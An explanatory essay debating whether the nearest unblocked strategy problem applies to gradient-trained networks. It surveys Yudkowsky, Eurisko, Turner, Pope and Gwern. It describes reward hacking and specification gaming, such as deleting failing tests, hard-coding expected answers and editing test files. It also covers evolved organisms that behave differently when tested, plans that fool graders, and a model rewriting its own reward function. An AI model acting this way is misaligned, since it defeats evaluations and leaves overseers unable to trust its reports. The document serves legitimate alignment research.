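# Does the nearest unblocked strategy problem apply to gradient-trained policies, or only to explicit maximisers?

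## The argument that a banned behaviour returns in a similar form

The nearest unblocked strategy problem is a predicted failure in the control of artificial intelligence (AI). Designers forbid a behaviour they dislike, and the AI system switches to the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the most similar option that serves the same criterion without triggering the ban. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what their designers intend. It casts doubt on the usual engineering practice of fixing faults as they appear.

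Researchers disagree about which systems have the problem. The argument originally concerned an explicit maximiser, an imagined machine that scores its available options and takes the highest-scoring one. Today's leading AI systems are instead neural networks, mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that training sets through many small corrections. Nobody has written a list of options or a score for ranking them into such a network. Critics of the argument hold that punishing a network for one bad act changes its dispositions, and so may suppress a whole class of bad acts. Defenders reply that training is already a kind of search, or that a network can itself learn to search.

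### The happiness machine and its patches

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital. Suppose a decision criterion ranks option X highest, and the designers add a penalty term P that they believe covers everything wrong with X. The next-best option may then be X′, the option most similar to X that does not trigger P.

His illustration starts with an AI whose utility function, the score by which it ranks outcomes, measures human happiness. At first the AI organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies with the garbage. Its programmers, encouraged, give it more computing power. It then understands the world better and starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers catch the plan in time and subtract 100 points from any event in which the AI administers heroin. The AI gets slightly smarter and plans to give people cocaine instead.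 They penalise all prohibited drugs on the official schedule, and it plans research into a drug that is not listed. They ban the AI from forcibly administering any psychoactive drug, and it plans to build an external device to do so. When they block that too, it plans to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. A penalty on persuading people to take drugs ends the campaign, and the AI returns to its earlier helpful tasks. The problem seems solved until the AI has become too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it notices that it could alter human brains to flood themselves with their own opiates.

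Yudkowsky also states the argument in general form. Preferences U₁ lead the AI to an optimum X₁ that the humans dislike. The humans add a penalty P₁, which yields new preferences U₂, and the best policy under U₂ looks acceptable. Then the range of options the AI can conceive of grows, and the best policy under U₂ becomes X₂, which resembles X₁ and differs from it by about the minimum needed to escape P₁. The process is treacherous because a programmer who tested the system after each patch (any change made to stop one observed behaviour) would often have seen the patch succeed, since the AI had not yet found the option that would defeat it.

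The replacement may resemble the original because whatever made X score well is usually not the feature by which the designers described X. Heroin scores well because it produces pleasure, but the ban applies to a specific molecule. If the score has a single peak at X and falls away in every direction, the best permitted option must lie on the edge of the banned region, since from any point further out a step towards the peak would improve the score. If there are several peaks, the best permitted option may look nothing like X. Yudkowsky was therefore right to claim only that the next-best thing "may be" very similar.

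### Three preconditions

On the Arbital page, Yudkowsky expects the problem to recur only if the AI is a consequentialist (a system that selects actions for their consequences) "or is conducting some other search" which, when blocked at X, may happen upon a similar X′ that fits the criterion that originally promoted X. The dispute over neural networks is about what counts as "some other search". If a search requires deliberating over options, the argument doesn't cover a network of trained habits. But it does cover natural selection and most of machine learning if a search is any process that tries variants and keeps the ones that score well, even when the finished product doesn't deliberate.

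The ambiguity appeared early, in an exchange in the comments. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that a design of the form "maximise X, but rule out some bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty" looked doomed, and so he doubted that anyone would build one. He suggested that an AI researcher who was unconcerned by the problem might expect that sophisticated systems will not pursue explicitly represented goals. Yudkowsky guessed that the real disagreement was whether advanced agents would "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He thought they would, and promised to note in the article that the problem arises from consequentialism "and/or bounded maximizing". Neither discussed how a penalty affects a network's weights.

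The domain must also be rich, meaning that the options around X are too many and too complicated for anyone to be sure of having described all the relevant ones. Noughts and crosses fails this condition because a designer who forbids the centre square can check that none of the other eight works almost like it. Chemistry easily meets the condition. A designer who rules out heroin should expect that some other compound, or some method that doesn't involve a compound, will have much the same effect.

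Finally, the designers must lack a complete specification of what they value. Chess is complex, but a chess program has an exact test for checkmate, so its programmers don't need an endless series of patches to tell it which final positions are good. Yudkowsky adds an exception, in which an early, incompetent chess program keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If the programmers forbid that move, the program may well move its queen to the left edge for the same reasons. The behaviour returns because the ban left its cause in place, not because the program cleverly sought a loophole, so the same thing could happen in a system that searches badly or barely at all.

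Yudkowsky did not think designers could solve the problem by showing the machine examples of what they do not want and letting it work out the rest. "Poisonous" is a single word to a human, but the set of molecules it covers has an extremely complicated boundary, and he expected the boundary of "low-value" to be worse. A human-made collection of examples marked "not the kind of X we mean" would probably leave many dimensions of that boundary uncovered. His view is an empirical bet about generalisation, as is the opposing hope that a system might infer the general rule from a handful of patches. He recommended having an AI work within a set of approved strategies, instead of within everything conceivable minus a list of prohibitions.

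### A maximiser with three options

In a simple numerical example, a system must write a program that passes a set of tests. It receives a proxy reward, a measured score that can differ from what the designers want. It has three options. Honest work earns 0.6 on average, because the problem is hard and some attempts fail. Exploit A, deleting the tests that fail, earns 1.0. Exploit B, writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, earns 0.95. Earning proxy reward without doing the intended work, as both exploits do, is called reward hacking or specification gaming.

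An explicit maximiser takes A, which has a measured score of 1.0. If the designers ban A, it takes B, which scores 0.95. It does the honest work, which scores 0.6, only when they ban both. The second ban is therefore the only one that leads to honest work, but it also causes the larger drop in the measured score.

Suppose the designers use a deduction in place of an outright ban, and take p points off whenever the system chooses A. The system abandons A as soon as p exceeds 0.05, because A is then worth less than B. Raising p from 0.06 to 100 changes nothing further. A harsher penalty makes A less attractive, but it does nothing to the comparison between B and honest work, which B wins by 0.35. Nor does it matter how often the maximiser chose B in the past. It may never have chosen B at all; B was always second on the list, and the ban on A promoted it. (For a network under gradient training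 the history matters a great deal, because how often it already produces B enters the calculation.)

The designers must therefore find every exploit that scores above 0.6, including any that the system has never displayed. If they ban two exploits but miss a third that scores 0.61, the problem remains. Making honest work score higher than any exploit would also solve the problem, but that would mean repairing the score, and the argument's premise is that nobody knows how to do so completely.

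### Eurisko and the fleet rules

Something like this sequence happened in 1981 and 1982 with Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University to search for useful concepts and for heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to search next. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat describes using it to design a fleet for the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, a war game in which each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on futuristic ships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Each ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, which allows something like 10⁵⁰ designs for a single ship, and a fleet could hold up to 100 ships. The domain was rich in Yudkowsky's sense. The game's designers had built a mathematical model of it and concluded that the best fleet was about twenty very large ships.

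Eurisko started near that design. It simulated battles between varied fleets, isolated the differences between winner and loser, turned them into design rules, and used those rules to guide the next variations. It produced a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small missile weapons, which won the 1981 tournament. Several of the fleet's strengths came from the wording of the tournament's rules, not from naval warfare. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew members and put 101 aboard, which left 100 after the first hit, still enough to run the ship.

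The organisers responded by patching the rules. Lenat describes one patch in detail in a companion paper on heuristics. The rules required every fleet to hold some tonnage back from battle as fuel tenders. Lenat's side used warships as tenders, and whenever a ship in the front line suffered moderate damage, it swapped places with a fresh one from the rear. The organisers changed the rules so that the swap was no longer instantaneous. By Lenat's account, the changes introduced more loopholes than they eliminated. One new loophole was another way to get a damaged ship out of the line, in which the ship fired on and sank itself so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

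A draft of rule changes in the Stanford archives gives some support from the organisers' side. In *TRILLION CREDIT SQUADRON Tournament Rules Modifications*, Housman (1982) complains of ships that are impossible to hit and of unrealistically rapid repairs, and proposes remedies for both. Like the program, human players exploited the rules. Housman writes that many of them used robot pilots to get around the limit on pilots, and that designers bought certain batteries of weapons only to exploit the rule for counting damage. Yudkowsky likewise observes that when a profitable practice is outlawed, people who obey the letter of the law often replace it with a similar one that is barely legal.

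Eurisko won again in 1982. According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, the final rules were announced only about a week before the tournament, too late for a search from scratch, but the general heuristics from the first year still applied. The organisers then asked Lenat not to come back and said they would end the tournaments if he won a third time.

The Eurisko case shows a search system finding new loopholes after its opponents changed the rules to stop it. It is weaker evidence that the replacement is the "nearest" unblocked strategy. The self-sinking ship closely resembled the trick it replaced, but the fleet as a whole changed a great deal. Most of the 1981 fleet was slow and heavily armoured, while most ships in the 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armour. Lenat also guided the search. After every twelve hours or so of machine time, he went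 through the results, weeded out rules he thought invalid and rewarded others, and he credited 60 per cent of the win to himself and 40 per cent to the program. *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suggests that the victory may reveal more about the game than about Eurisko, since any program that simulated enough battles might have won. That would make Eurisko less impressive as artificial intelligence, but it would strengthen the case as an example of this problem, because it would mean that quite ordinary search can find new loopholes when the rules are intricate.

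Outsiders could check little of this for decades because Lenat kept the source code to himself. White_Flame reports finding it in public archives (*Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*), and seveno4 has published a version that runs on a modern revival of the old programming environment (*EURISKO*).

### Where the search could happen

Eurisko and the happiness machine both search explicitly. Judging whether a neural network does anything comparable requires some terms from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. The system being trained has a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. In a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the policy assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The model attempts a task, usually several times with some randomness, and a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward. An algorithm then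 adjusts the model's weights slightly to make attempts with above-average reward more probable and the others less so. This adjustment is a form of gradient descent, and the network produced by many thousands of such steps is a gradient-trained policy. A penalty is a deduction from the reward when the grader detects a specified behaviour.

The nearest unblocked strategy argument concerns measures aimed at a particular behaviour. Developers also use KL penalties, which limit change in general by lowering the reward according to how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of an earlier, trusted policy. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* (2025) describes all current cutting-edge language models as trained with such a penalty, and argues that it stops being reliable for an advanced agent when the earlier policy is only a predictive model of a trusted one. *Optimizing the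 Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a hard constraint can sometimes remove an exploit more directly.

This arrangement is very different from Yudkowsky's story, in which the programmers edit the function that the AI uses to choose its actions. In reinforcement learning, the penalty goes into a number that the training algorithm uses, and the network need never compute that number, during training or afterwards. The penalty affects the network only by changing its weights. If a search can move from X to X′, it must happen somewhere else.

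The search for a substitute could take place during training. Training-time selection strengthens whatever sampled behaviour earned above-average reward. If the banned behaviour A now carries a penalty and a similar behaviour B turns up among the attempts, selection can make B more common over many updates, although the network never weighed one against the other. Eurisko's fleets were produced in a comparable way. Lenat's machines did all the searching before the tournament, and the ships compared no options during the battles, which were mostly tactically trivial.

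It could also take place while the finished system works. Run-time search is the trained system's own comparison of options during a task. A language model that reasons in writing may list several ways to finish a job, note that its instructions forbid one of them, and pick another. No weight changes, and the substitute can appear the first time the model meets the prohibition, even if training never rewarded it. (Developers sometimes add a search from outside, by drawing many answers from a fixed model and keeping the one that scores best. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* treats that selection as a separate place for optimisation to act, and the choosing there belongs to the developers' machinery and not to the model.)

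Training-time selection and run-time search can each occur without the other. Strong selection might produce a network that runs on habit alone, and a lightly trained model might still reason its way around every rule in its instructions. An experimenter can begin to separate the two by freezing the weights and then announcing a new ban. Any substitute behaviour must then come from something the network already does, either comparing options or falling back on its next most frequent habit, since it has not been trained on that ban. Whether the nearest unblocked strategy problem applies to gradient-trained policies therefore needs separate answers for training-time selection and run-time search, because evidence about the first does not settle the second.

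## The view that only explicit searchers look for loopholes

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who publishes as TurnTrout, has made much of the case against applying Yudkowsky's argument to trained networks. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes the assumption that a system trained on a reward will end up trying to get that reward, which Turner finds in standard textbooks and admits he held throughout his doctorate on reinforcement learning. If the assumption were true, a penalty would lower one option in the network's ranking and the network would choose the next one down, but Turner denies that training produces any such ranking.

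### What reward leaves behind

He gives the example of a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to it and makes them more likely in similar situations. These might include noticing that the pizza shop is nearby, reaching for a wallet at the till and lifting the slice. None of these thoughts is about reward, so the person becomes keener on pizza without coming to want the reward signal itself. A desire for reward itself could develop, but most directly in somebody who was already eating pizza because it would be rewarding.

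Turner then imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The button strengthens the computations running at that moment, which concern rubbish and bins. If the robot later works out what the button does, it will have no habit of seeking it, because no such habit was ever strengthened. If it has come to care about tidy rooms, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would gradually turn the robot into one that presses buttons instead of tidying.

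In November 2022 Turner corrected part of this account. He had written that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but he decided that this was not true in general. In the revised essay, he says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The effect of a penalty then depends heavily on how broad these kinds are. Turner expects them to follow the concepts a network already has. For example, someone who runs away from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from all large furry animals. By the same reasoning, a penalty for deleting tests might make a network averse to cheating on tests of any sort. This would be class generalisation, in which penalising one behaviour also changes unpenalised behaviours of the same kind.

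The old assumption holds for some learning algorithms. Value iteration keeps a table with an estimated value for every situation, and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to the ones that lead to it. If cocaine on the other side of the world carried a huge reward, its value would spread through the table until the learner set off to fetch it. Such a learner has Yudkowsky's problem in full, because if cocaine were banned, it would pursue whatever had the next-highest value in the table. But Turner points out that real systems don't meet the conditions of the theorems that guarantee this result. A machine that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so real machines leave most actions untried. A network trained on its own attempts has no stored value for a trick it has never encountered.

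Turner also answers the objection that training selects networks for high reward and should therefore produce networks that seek it. He replies that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, yet humans do not spend their lives pursuing it. Selection also acts equally on everything that accompanies the reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects just as strongly as for getting reward. This is a good reply to the claim that networks must come to value reward, but it does not show that they will avoid loopholes. If a grader gives full marks both to programs that solve the problem and to programs with hard-coded answers, training selects for both equally.

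Turner confines his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it receives, without building a model of the world for planning. He grants that AIXI, a theoretical agent that evaluates every possible course of action, would pursue reward regardless of the consequences. For the systems in between, he guesses that the key factor is how much of their computation is run-time search. Restricting the claim to model-free training does not settle how much a trained network searches, since a model-free algorithm can still produce a network that plans.

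### Agents that try to fool a grader

Turner agrees with Yudkowsky about explicit maximisers. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (Turner and Garrett Baker, 2022) considers a machine in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them by how many diamonds it expects them to produce. An actor motivated only by high ratings will look for any plan that raises its rating, including plans that trick the grader and produce no diamonds. Turner and Baker argue that designers could not fix this by having the grader give the lowest possible score to any plan that looks suspicious, because that would amount to specifying an adequate score for every possible plan. The programmers of the happiness machine fail at the same task.

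They compare two imaginary children. The first child's mother has made him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour. The second child's mother has made him care about working hard and behaving well. While the boys are young, they act alike. As the first boy grows cleverer, he discovers errors in his mother's judgement. For example, she has a soft spot for the gym teacher, so she approves when her son spends time near the teacher. Eventually he finds that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard, with his head at a certain angle, would raise her rating to 10 million, when it is usually 8 or 9. The second boy has no interest in such discoveries, because the scribbling involves no hard work.

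The underlying statistical effect is the optimiser's curse, which means that whoever picks the highest-rated of many options tends to pick one that is overrated. Suppose all plans are equally good, and their ratings have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best-rated of three plans is then overrated by about 0.85 points on average, the best of a thousand by 3.2 and the best of a million by 4.9. This growth is slow enough that, if errors always behaved this way, even an enormous search would do limited harm. Turner and Baker's argument depends on there being a few plans whose ratings are wrong by a vast amount, like the scribbles rated at 10 million. A person who compares three plans will almost never come across one of these, but a search through all possible plans is certain to find one.

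Most real decisions, on this view, resemble the comparison of three plans. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Turner describes somebody who thinks of a few plans, asks how good each one feels and takes the best. That person uses a grader but does not live for its approval. The second boy decides much the same way on his first day at school. His friends are talking about a video game, he foresees that the talk will distract him in his maths lesson, and he gets away by asking one of them about the homework. He finds a good plan because he cares about working hard, and he never asks which of all conceivable plans he would rate highest. Turner thinks a trained network could be motivated like that too. (Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pressed him on where the few plans come from.)

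Both essays exempt ordinary reinforcement learning from their criticism. A grader that assigns rewards during training changes the network, but the network need not be motivated by the grader's evaluations. Turner is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and he takes this as a reason to give up designs in which the actor is motivated by the grader's output. He also allows that the danger shrinks as the number of available actions falls, and that it disappears if designers list a few plans they approve of. These exceptions match Yudkowsky's views that the problem needs a rich domain and that an AI should work within a set of approved strategies.

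The parable is less helpful for predicting which child a given course of training will produce. Since the two boys behave alike at first, a grader who sees only their behaviour cannot reward the second over the first during that period. Turner would answer that training builds on whatever concepts were already active in the network, which are more likely to be about the work than about the mother's opinion of it. That is plausible for a robot surrounded by rubbish, but less so for a language model trained on a lot of text about tests and grading.

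Turner also concedes more than he seems to intend. The second boy isn't looking for ways to fool himself, but he can still be fooled, for instance into letting a friend operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. In an agent with several drives, however, one drive may fool another. In Turner's example, an agent's desire for luxuries leads it to consider buying a golden laptop and to dwell on how the purchase would stimulate the economy, so that its desire to help people also favours the purchase. He identifies this with motivated reasoning in humans and expects it to fade in a sufficiently intelligent agent. Until it fades, such an agent has a version of the nearest unblocked strategy problem without maximising anything overall. For example, a network with a strong drive to make tests pass and a trained aversion to deleting them could settle on a plan that satisfies the drive and doesn't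 look like deletion.

### How far a correction might spread

If networks don't search for loopholes in their instructions, they might learn more from a patch than its literal content. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed making use of this. In his example, a cleaning robot hurries through its work and knocks over a white vase. The designers forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, then add patches for red, black and mauve-turquoise vases. Armstrong suggested giving the robot the whole list of patches as evidence and having it learn what they have in common, which is presumably that it shouldn't break vases. He noted that even the first patch requires some generalisation, since the robot must recognise a white vase in any room and any light.

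Armstrong hoped that a system given a varied enough set of patches might generalise to prohibitions nobody had written down, such as one against imprisoning small children. He also worried that it might instead learn to manipulate the human. Each patch records a case where a person saw something and objected. The patches therefore fit both "avoid what harms people" and "avoid what people notice and object to", and a system that learned the second rule could satisfy it by controlling what people notice. In the vase example, the intended rule is the simplest, because "don't break vases" is shorter than a list of colours. Where the unintended rule is simpler, a preference for simple rules will make the system more likely to learn it.

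Models seem to differ in whether they group misdeeds as people do. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit to study how reward hacking emerges. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning produced less hacking than expected. The group suspects that Qwen 3 models that have learned to hack some coding problems tend not to hack others. When it trained models directly on examples of hacking, GPT-OSS models extended the habit to other problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. These experiments encouraged hacking rather than penalising it. Still, if a network learns to use each exploit separately, it may well learn to avoid each one separately too, and its designers would then have to ban them one by one.

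Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the 2022 essay, is more confident about generalisation. Yudkowsky argues that evolution made humans want ripe fruit and fresh meat, yet they came to love ice cream, which did not exist while they were evolving. He infers that an AI's goals may depart just as far from what its training favoured. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope answers that evolution shaped the genome, which is comparable to the code that runs a training process, while each person learns their tastes afresh. People come to like ice cream because they eat it and their reward circuits respond. The example therefore compares two learners trained in different environments, and is poor evidence about how one learner behaves outside its training. Pope concludes that developers should not reward AI systems for bad actions.

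He adds that this is not easy, since the reward often comes from another trained network, and nobody knows exactly what that network rewards. Nearest unblocked strategies make it harder still, because a developer can withhold reward only from bad actions that the grader recognises, and the substitute in Yudkowsky's argument is by definition an option that does not trigger the prohibition. Pope summarises the common understanding of reward as the idea that a learner rewarded for something will tend to do similar things in future. If so, we should expect a network that has received full reward for one undetected exploit to try others like it.

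Pope also rejects the comparison between alignment and computer security. In security, he argues, a defence that stops 99 per cent of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. A training method that gives good results 99 per cent of the time faces no such opponent, since gradient descent does not change its tendencies in order to defeat the method. He is right that the training algorithm is not an adversary, but training can still select for exploits without one. If a grader misses one exploit in every hundred, the policy is rewarded for that exploit, and further training makes it more common.

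Pope also points out that when a prompt tells a language model that its choices will affect which texts go into its future training data, the model does not simply choose the texts that are easiest to predict, as it would if its goal were to minimise its prediction error. He adds that in 2023 it was users who tried to get ChatGPT to break its rules, and that the model did not steer ordinary conversations towards its own weak points. Both observations support Turner's claim that networks do not adopt their training objective as a goal. They are weaker evidence about loopholes, because a model has much less to gain from a loophole when it answers questions in conversation than when it must make a set of tests pass.

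### Reward optimisation and specification gaming

When language models later became notorious for reward hacking, people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. In an essay on the models of 2025, he blames the confusion on the phrase "reward hacking", which Dario Amodei and colleagues had used in 2016 for two different things. Turner calls the first reward optimisation, in which a system tries to raise the numerical signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that computes it or by searching for the input its particular grader scores highest. The second is specification gaming, in which a system finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as writing the expected answers into a program instead of implementing the function it was asked for. He maintains that people have observed almost entirely specification gaming. He doesn't play down the problem,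 and describes Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the worst corner-cutter he had used.

The two are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely for doing well, or repeating how its training texts talk about AI. It may pursue reward as a means to something else or for its own sake, and Turner had argued against only the last of these possibilities. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes a test environment in which coding agents can easily cheat, either by hard-coding the expected outputs or by editing the test files. Editing the tests looks like tampering with reward because it changes how the agent's work is measured, but the agent's aim may only be to make the program pass.

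Turner retracts one argument he made in 2022. He had reasoned that reward can strengthen only the thoughts a system has. Early in training, he thought, a system would know nothing about reward, and other goals would be established by the time it learned about it. He overlooked pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text before reinforcement learning begins. A pretrained model already has the concept of reward, so it can think about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, and training can strengthen those thoughts.

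He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he used to, partly for that reason. Models have also been trained on many texts containing the claim that clever AI systems pursue reward, and may act out the stereotype once they identify as such systems. Somebody could probably produce a reward optimiser on purpose, perhaps just by telling a model to put reward first, because models have turned out to be easier to direct than he expected. He still predicts that reward optimisers won't arise spontaneously. As evidence, he cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an Anthropic experiment that nudged a model towards rewriting its own reward function. By his count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

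Turner has specified what published result would prove him wrong. A system trained by reinforcement learning would have to be offered a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, and take the reward over 70 per cent of the time across diverse tasks. The behaviour would have to come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that encourage it. The system would also have to tamper with the reward signal or deceive the process that assigns it; finding an unintended way to complete the task would not count. His second prediction, about the cause of the behaviour, would fail only if the first failed and there was also evidence that the behaviour did not come from training on text about AI, such as a replication on a model whose training text never mentioned AI.

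These criteria are clear enough to be useful, and they show that the dispute over reward has little to do with the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Suppose developers penalise a model for deleting failing tests, and it starts hard-coding the expected answers. When they penalise that too, it starts catching errors and reporting success. The model would have moved from one exploit to the next, as Yudkowsky predicted, and both of Turner's predictions would still hold because the model never pursued the reward signal.

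### Finding loopholes without wanting reward

Networks that game their specifications could be like a third boy, whom the parable of the two boys leaves out. He once copied his answers from a classmate, got good marks, and kept copying until it became a habit. He has no theory of what his teacher rewards and doesn't care about learning the material. If the teacher moves the classmate away, he may copy from whoever sits on his other side. Yudkowsky's early chess program has the same fault when it moves its queen to the left edge of the board after the right edge is forbidden.

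Turner's account of reward explains how a network could learn to exploit a loophole without representing reward at all. If an attempt at a programming task happens to include the expected answers, the tests pass and the update strengthens whatever led to the trick, such as a tendency to look for the expected values and copy them. So the evidence that networks don't value reward, even if correct, does not show that they won't find substitutes for a banned exploit.

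Turner uses an exchange with John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, to show that he never meant *Reward is not the optimization target* to cover specification gaming. Wentworth had criticised Turner's detailed story about using simple rewards to train an AI that cares about diamonds. By Turner's account, Wentworth complained that the story gave no reason why the AI wouldn't game the specification. Turner cites his essay constantly, yet he did not cite it in his reply. Wentworth's complaint has force because human graders make systematic mistakes, and a habit that exploits a simple, regular mistake will earn more reward than the habit the designers intended.

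On his account, a network still differs from an explicit maximiser. In the example with three options, the maximiser switches from test deletion to the second exploit at once, even if it has never used that exploit before. A network that has never produced the exploit in training has no tendency towards it for the reward to strengthen, so it might turn to honest work instead, unless it works out the exploit during a task. The penalty might also make the network less inclined to cheat in any form, but that is a separate claim from the one about valuing reward and needs its own evidence.

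The first commenter on the forum version of *Reward is not the optimization target* agreed that learned policies probably can't be described purely as optimising anything. But he was sceptical of the particular departures from optimisation Turner had in mind, and noted that developers typically use gradient descent to find policies that get a lot of reward.

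## The view that any strong selection is enough

A defender of Yudkowsky's argument can accept that no trained network wants reward, or even represents it. Training still keeps whatever earns reward and discards the rest, and that may be enough to produce a substitute for a banned behaviour. Other defenders argue from how a network forms plans, or from its ability to reason around an obstacle. These arguments depend on different assumptions, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

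### Selection without a goal

In 2000 the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying the evolution of simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they replicated. According to *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, his program paused whenever a mutation occurred and timed the new organism's copying in a separate test environment. It then deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Eventually, organisms evolved that stopped replicating during the test and resumed in the main simulation. Ofria then made the test environment harder to detect, but that didn't solve the problem either.

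None of these organisms had any concept of a test or of Ofria. Mutation produced variants, the filter deleted those that replicated quickly where Ofria was measuring, and some of the survivors replicated quickly only elsewhere. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* therefore treats the deception as a property of the environment and its overseer more than of the organisms. Ofria eventually solved the problem by watching for the unwanted outcome itself and stopping it as it began. He could do this because he knew exactly what he wanted to prevent, whereas designers who penalise one form of cheating usually can't describe all the others.

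In gradient training, random sampling corresponds to mutation, and the reward corresponds to Ofria's filter. The critics reply that selection acts only on behaviour that occurs. How much this protects against a given exploit depends on how much the policy explores. If each attempt has a chance q of containing the exploit, the chance that it appears at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. In a million attempts, an exploit with a chance of one in 100,000 appears about ten times, while one with a chance of one in a billion has a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing.

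So the critics are right about any particular exploit that is rare enough. But a rich domain contains many exploits, and training can strengthen whichever one appears. If there are a thousand, each with a one in a billion chance of appearing per attempt, the chance that at least one appears in a million attempts is about 63 per cent. A single appearance may not be enough to establish the exploit, because one update changes the weights only slightly. But an exploit can also develop gradually from harmless behaviour if each step towards it earns a little more reward than the last.

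One of Turner's defenders accepted that training would reinforce any cheating the system found, but still did not expect much cheating unless the exploit lay more or less directly in the system's path, because training moves a network gradually towards ways of thinking that already earn reward. The other person in the exchange, who had worked in computer security, guessed that a system of roughly human ability could very easily cheat at reinforcement learning as developers actually implement it. Both may be right about different tasks. In a programming exercise, for example, the exploit is often directly in the system's path because the expected answers are in the next file.

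Training might even strengthen a general habit of looking for exploits. In a discussion of whether safety measures must withstand deliberate attack, one commenter imagined an agent with two networks, one that proposes actions and another that estimates their value. About once every 100 training steps, the agent finds an action that the second network overrates, and exploits the error for about 50 steps until human feedback corrects it. The correction is made in the second network, so the habit of trying odd tricks earns reward half the time and is never punished. Another commenter answered that habits of honest work would keep earning reward and gradually replace the habit of trying tricks. That is plausible if the two compete on every task, but an agent could work honestly most of the time and use tricks only on tasks where honest work fails.

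### Researchers also select

Another critic of Turner pointed out that the researchers who design reinforcement learning algorithms do want to build reward maximisers. Policies should behave most like maximisers where these researchers care most about performance. For example, the critic guessed that a policy trained with Dreamer, an algorithm built for high performance, would behave more like a maximiser when looking for cheese in a maze than the policies in an existing maze experiment. Its researchers only needed an algorithm good enough to produce policies they could study.

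Turner agreed that the point was worth making and said he might take up a bet about Dreamer. But he had already considered the pressure that humans apply and concluded it was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward. The difference in scale supports his view, since a research team might compare a few hundred training runs, while a single run can involve millions of attempts.

Selection by researchers could matter more for loopholes, because it doesn't have to give a network any new goal. Suppose a team trains a model with each of ten versions of a penalty, then keeps the one with the highest test score among those never caught cheating. If one of the ten cheats in a way the team can't detect, there is a good chance the team will keep it. The team would then have selected the substitute exploit by accident, even if gradient descent didn't tend to favour it in the other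 nine runs.

### Networks that learn to change course

The essayist Gwern objects more directly, arguing that some reinforcement learning systems do optimise reward, and that a training algorithm that does no planning can produce a network that plans. His example is evolution, which does no planning but produced humans, who plan their moves when they want to win at Go.

He borrows an example from the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick. A network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. If the network is simple and has no input, a basic policy-gradient algorithm trains it always to choose left. When the experimenter stops training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left. Turner's account fits this network exactly, because the network learned an action that training happened to select and does not pursue the reward. But if the network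 has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, the same kind of algorithm can train it to track where the reward is. After the swap, this network chooses the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, although its weights are frozen.

This is close to the test that separates run-time search from training-time selection, in which an experimenter freezes the weights and then blocks the usual behaviour. The second network finds the alternative by itself. However, the example works only if the payment also moved during training. If the left lever had always paid, a network that ignored its history would have earned just as much as one that used it, and training would not have favoured the second. Gwern's argument therefore requires that the network has trained enough on varied tasks and has enough memory to use what it observes. Large language models plausibly meet both conditions.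 They don't usually receive their reward as an input, but their inputs include error messages and failed tests, which can serve the same purpose.

Gwern allows that training may not always lead to planning. Planning takes a lot of computation, and when the same situation keeps recurring, training may replace it with a habit that takes less. He sees no sharp line between systems that plan and systems that act from habit, and he thinks what training produces depends on the environment, the data and the amount of computation.

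Gwern and Turner also disagreed about AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go and chess. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and a neural network estimates how good the resulting positions are. Gwern says that this system clearly optimises reward, because a longer search corrects errors in the estimates and approaches the true result of the game. He points out that such programs give up pieces or territory for a safer win when they are ahead and take large risks when they are behind, as one would expect if only winning is rewarded, not the margin. Turner replies that he would say a system optimises reward only if most of its power came from searching on the reward itself. AlphaZero depends heavily on learned estimates, which might track something that merely accompanied reward in training.

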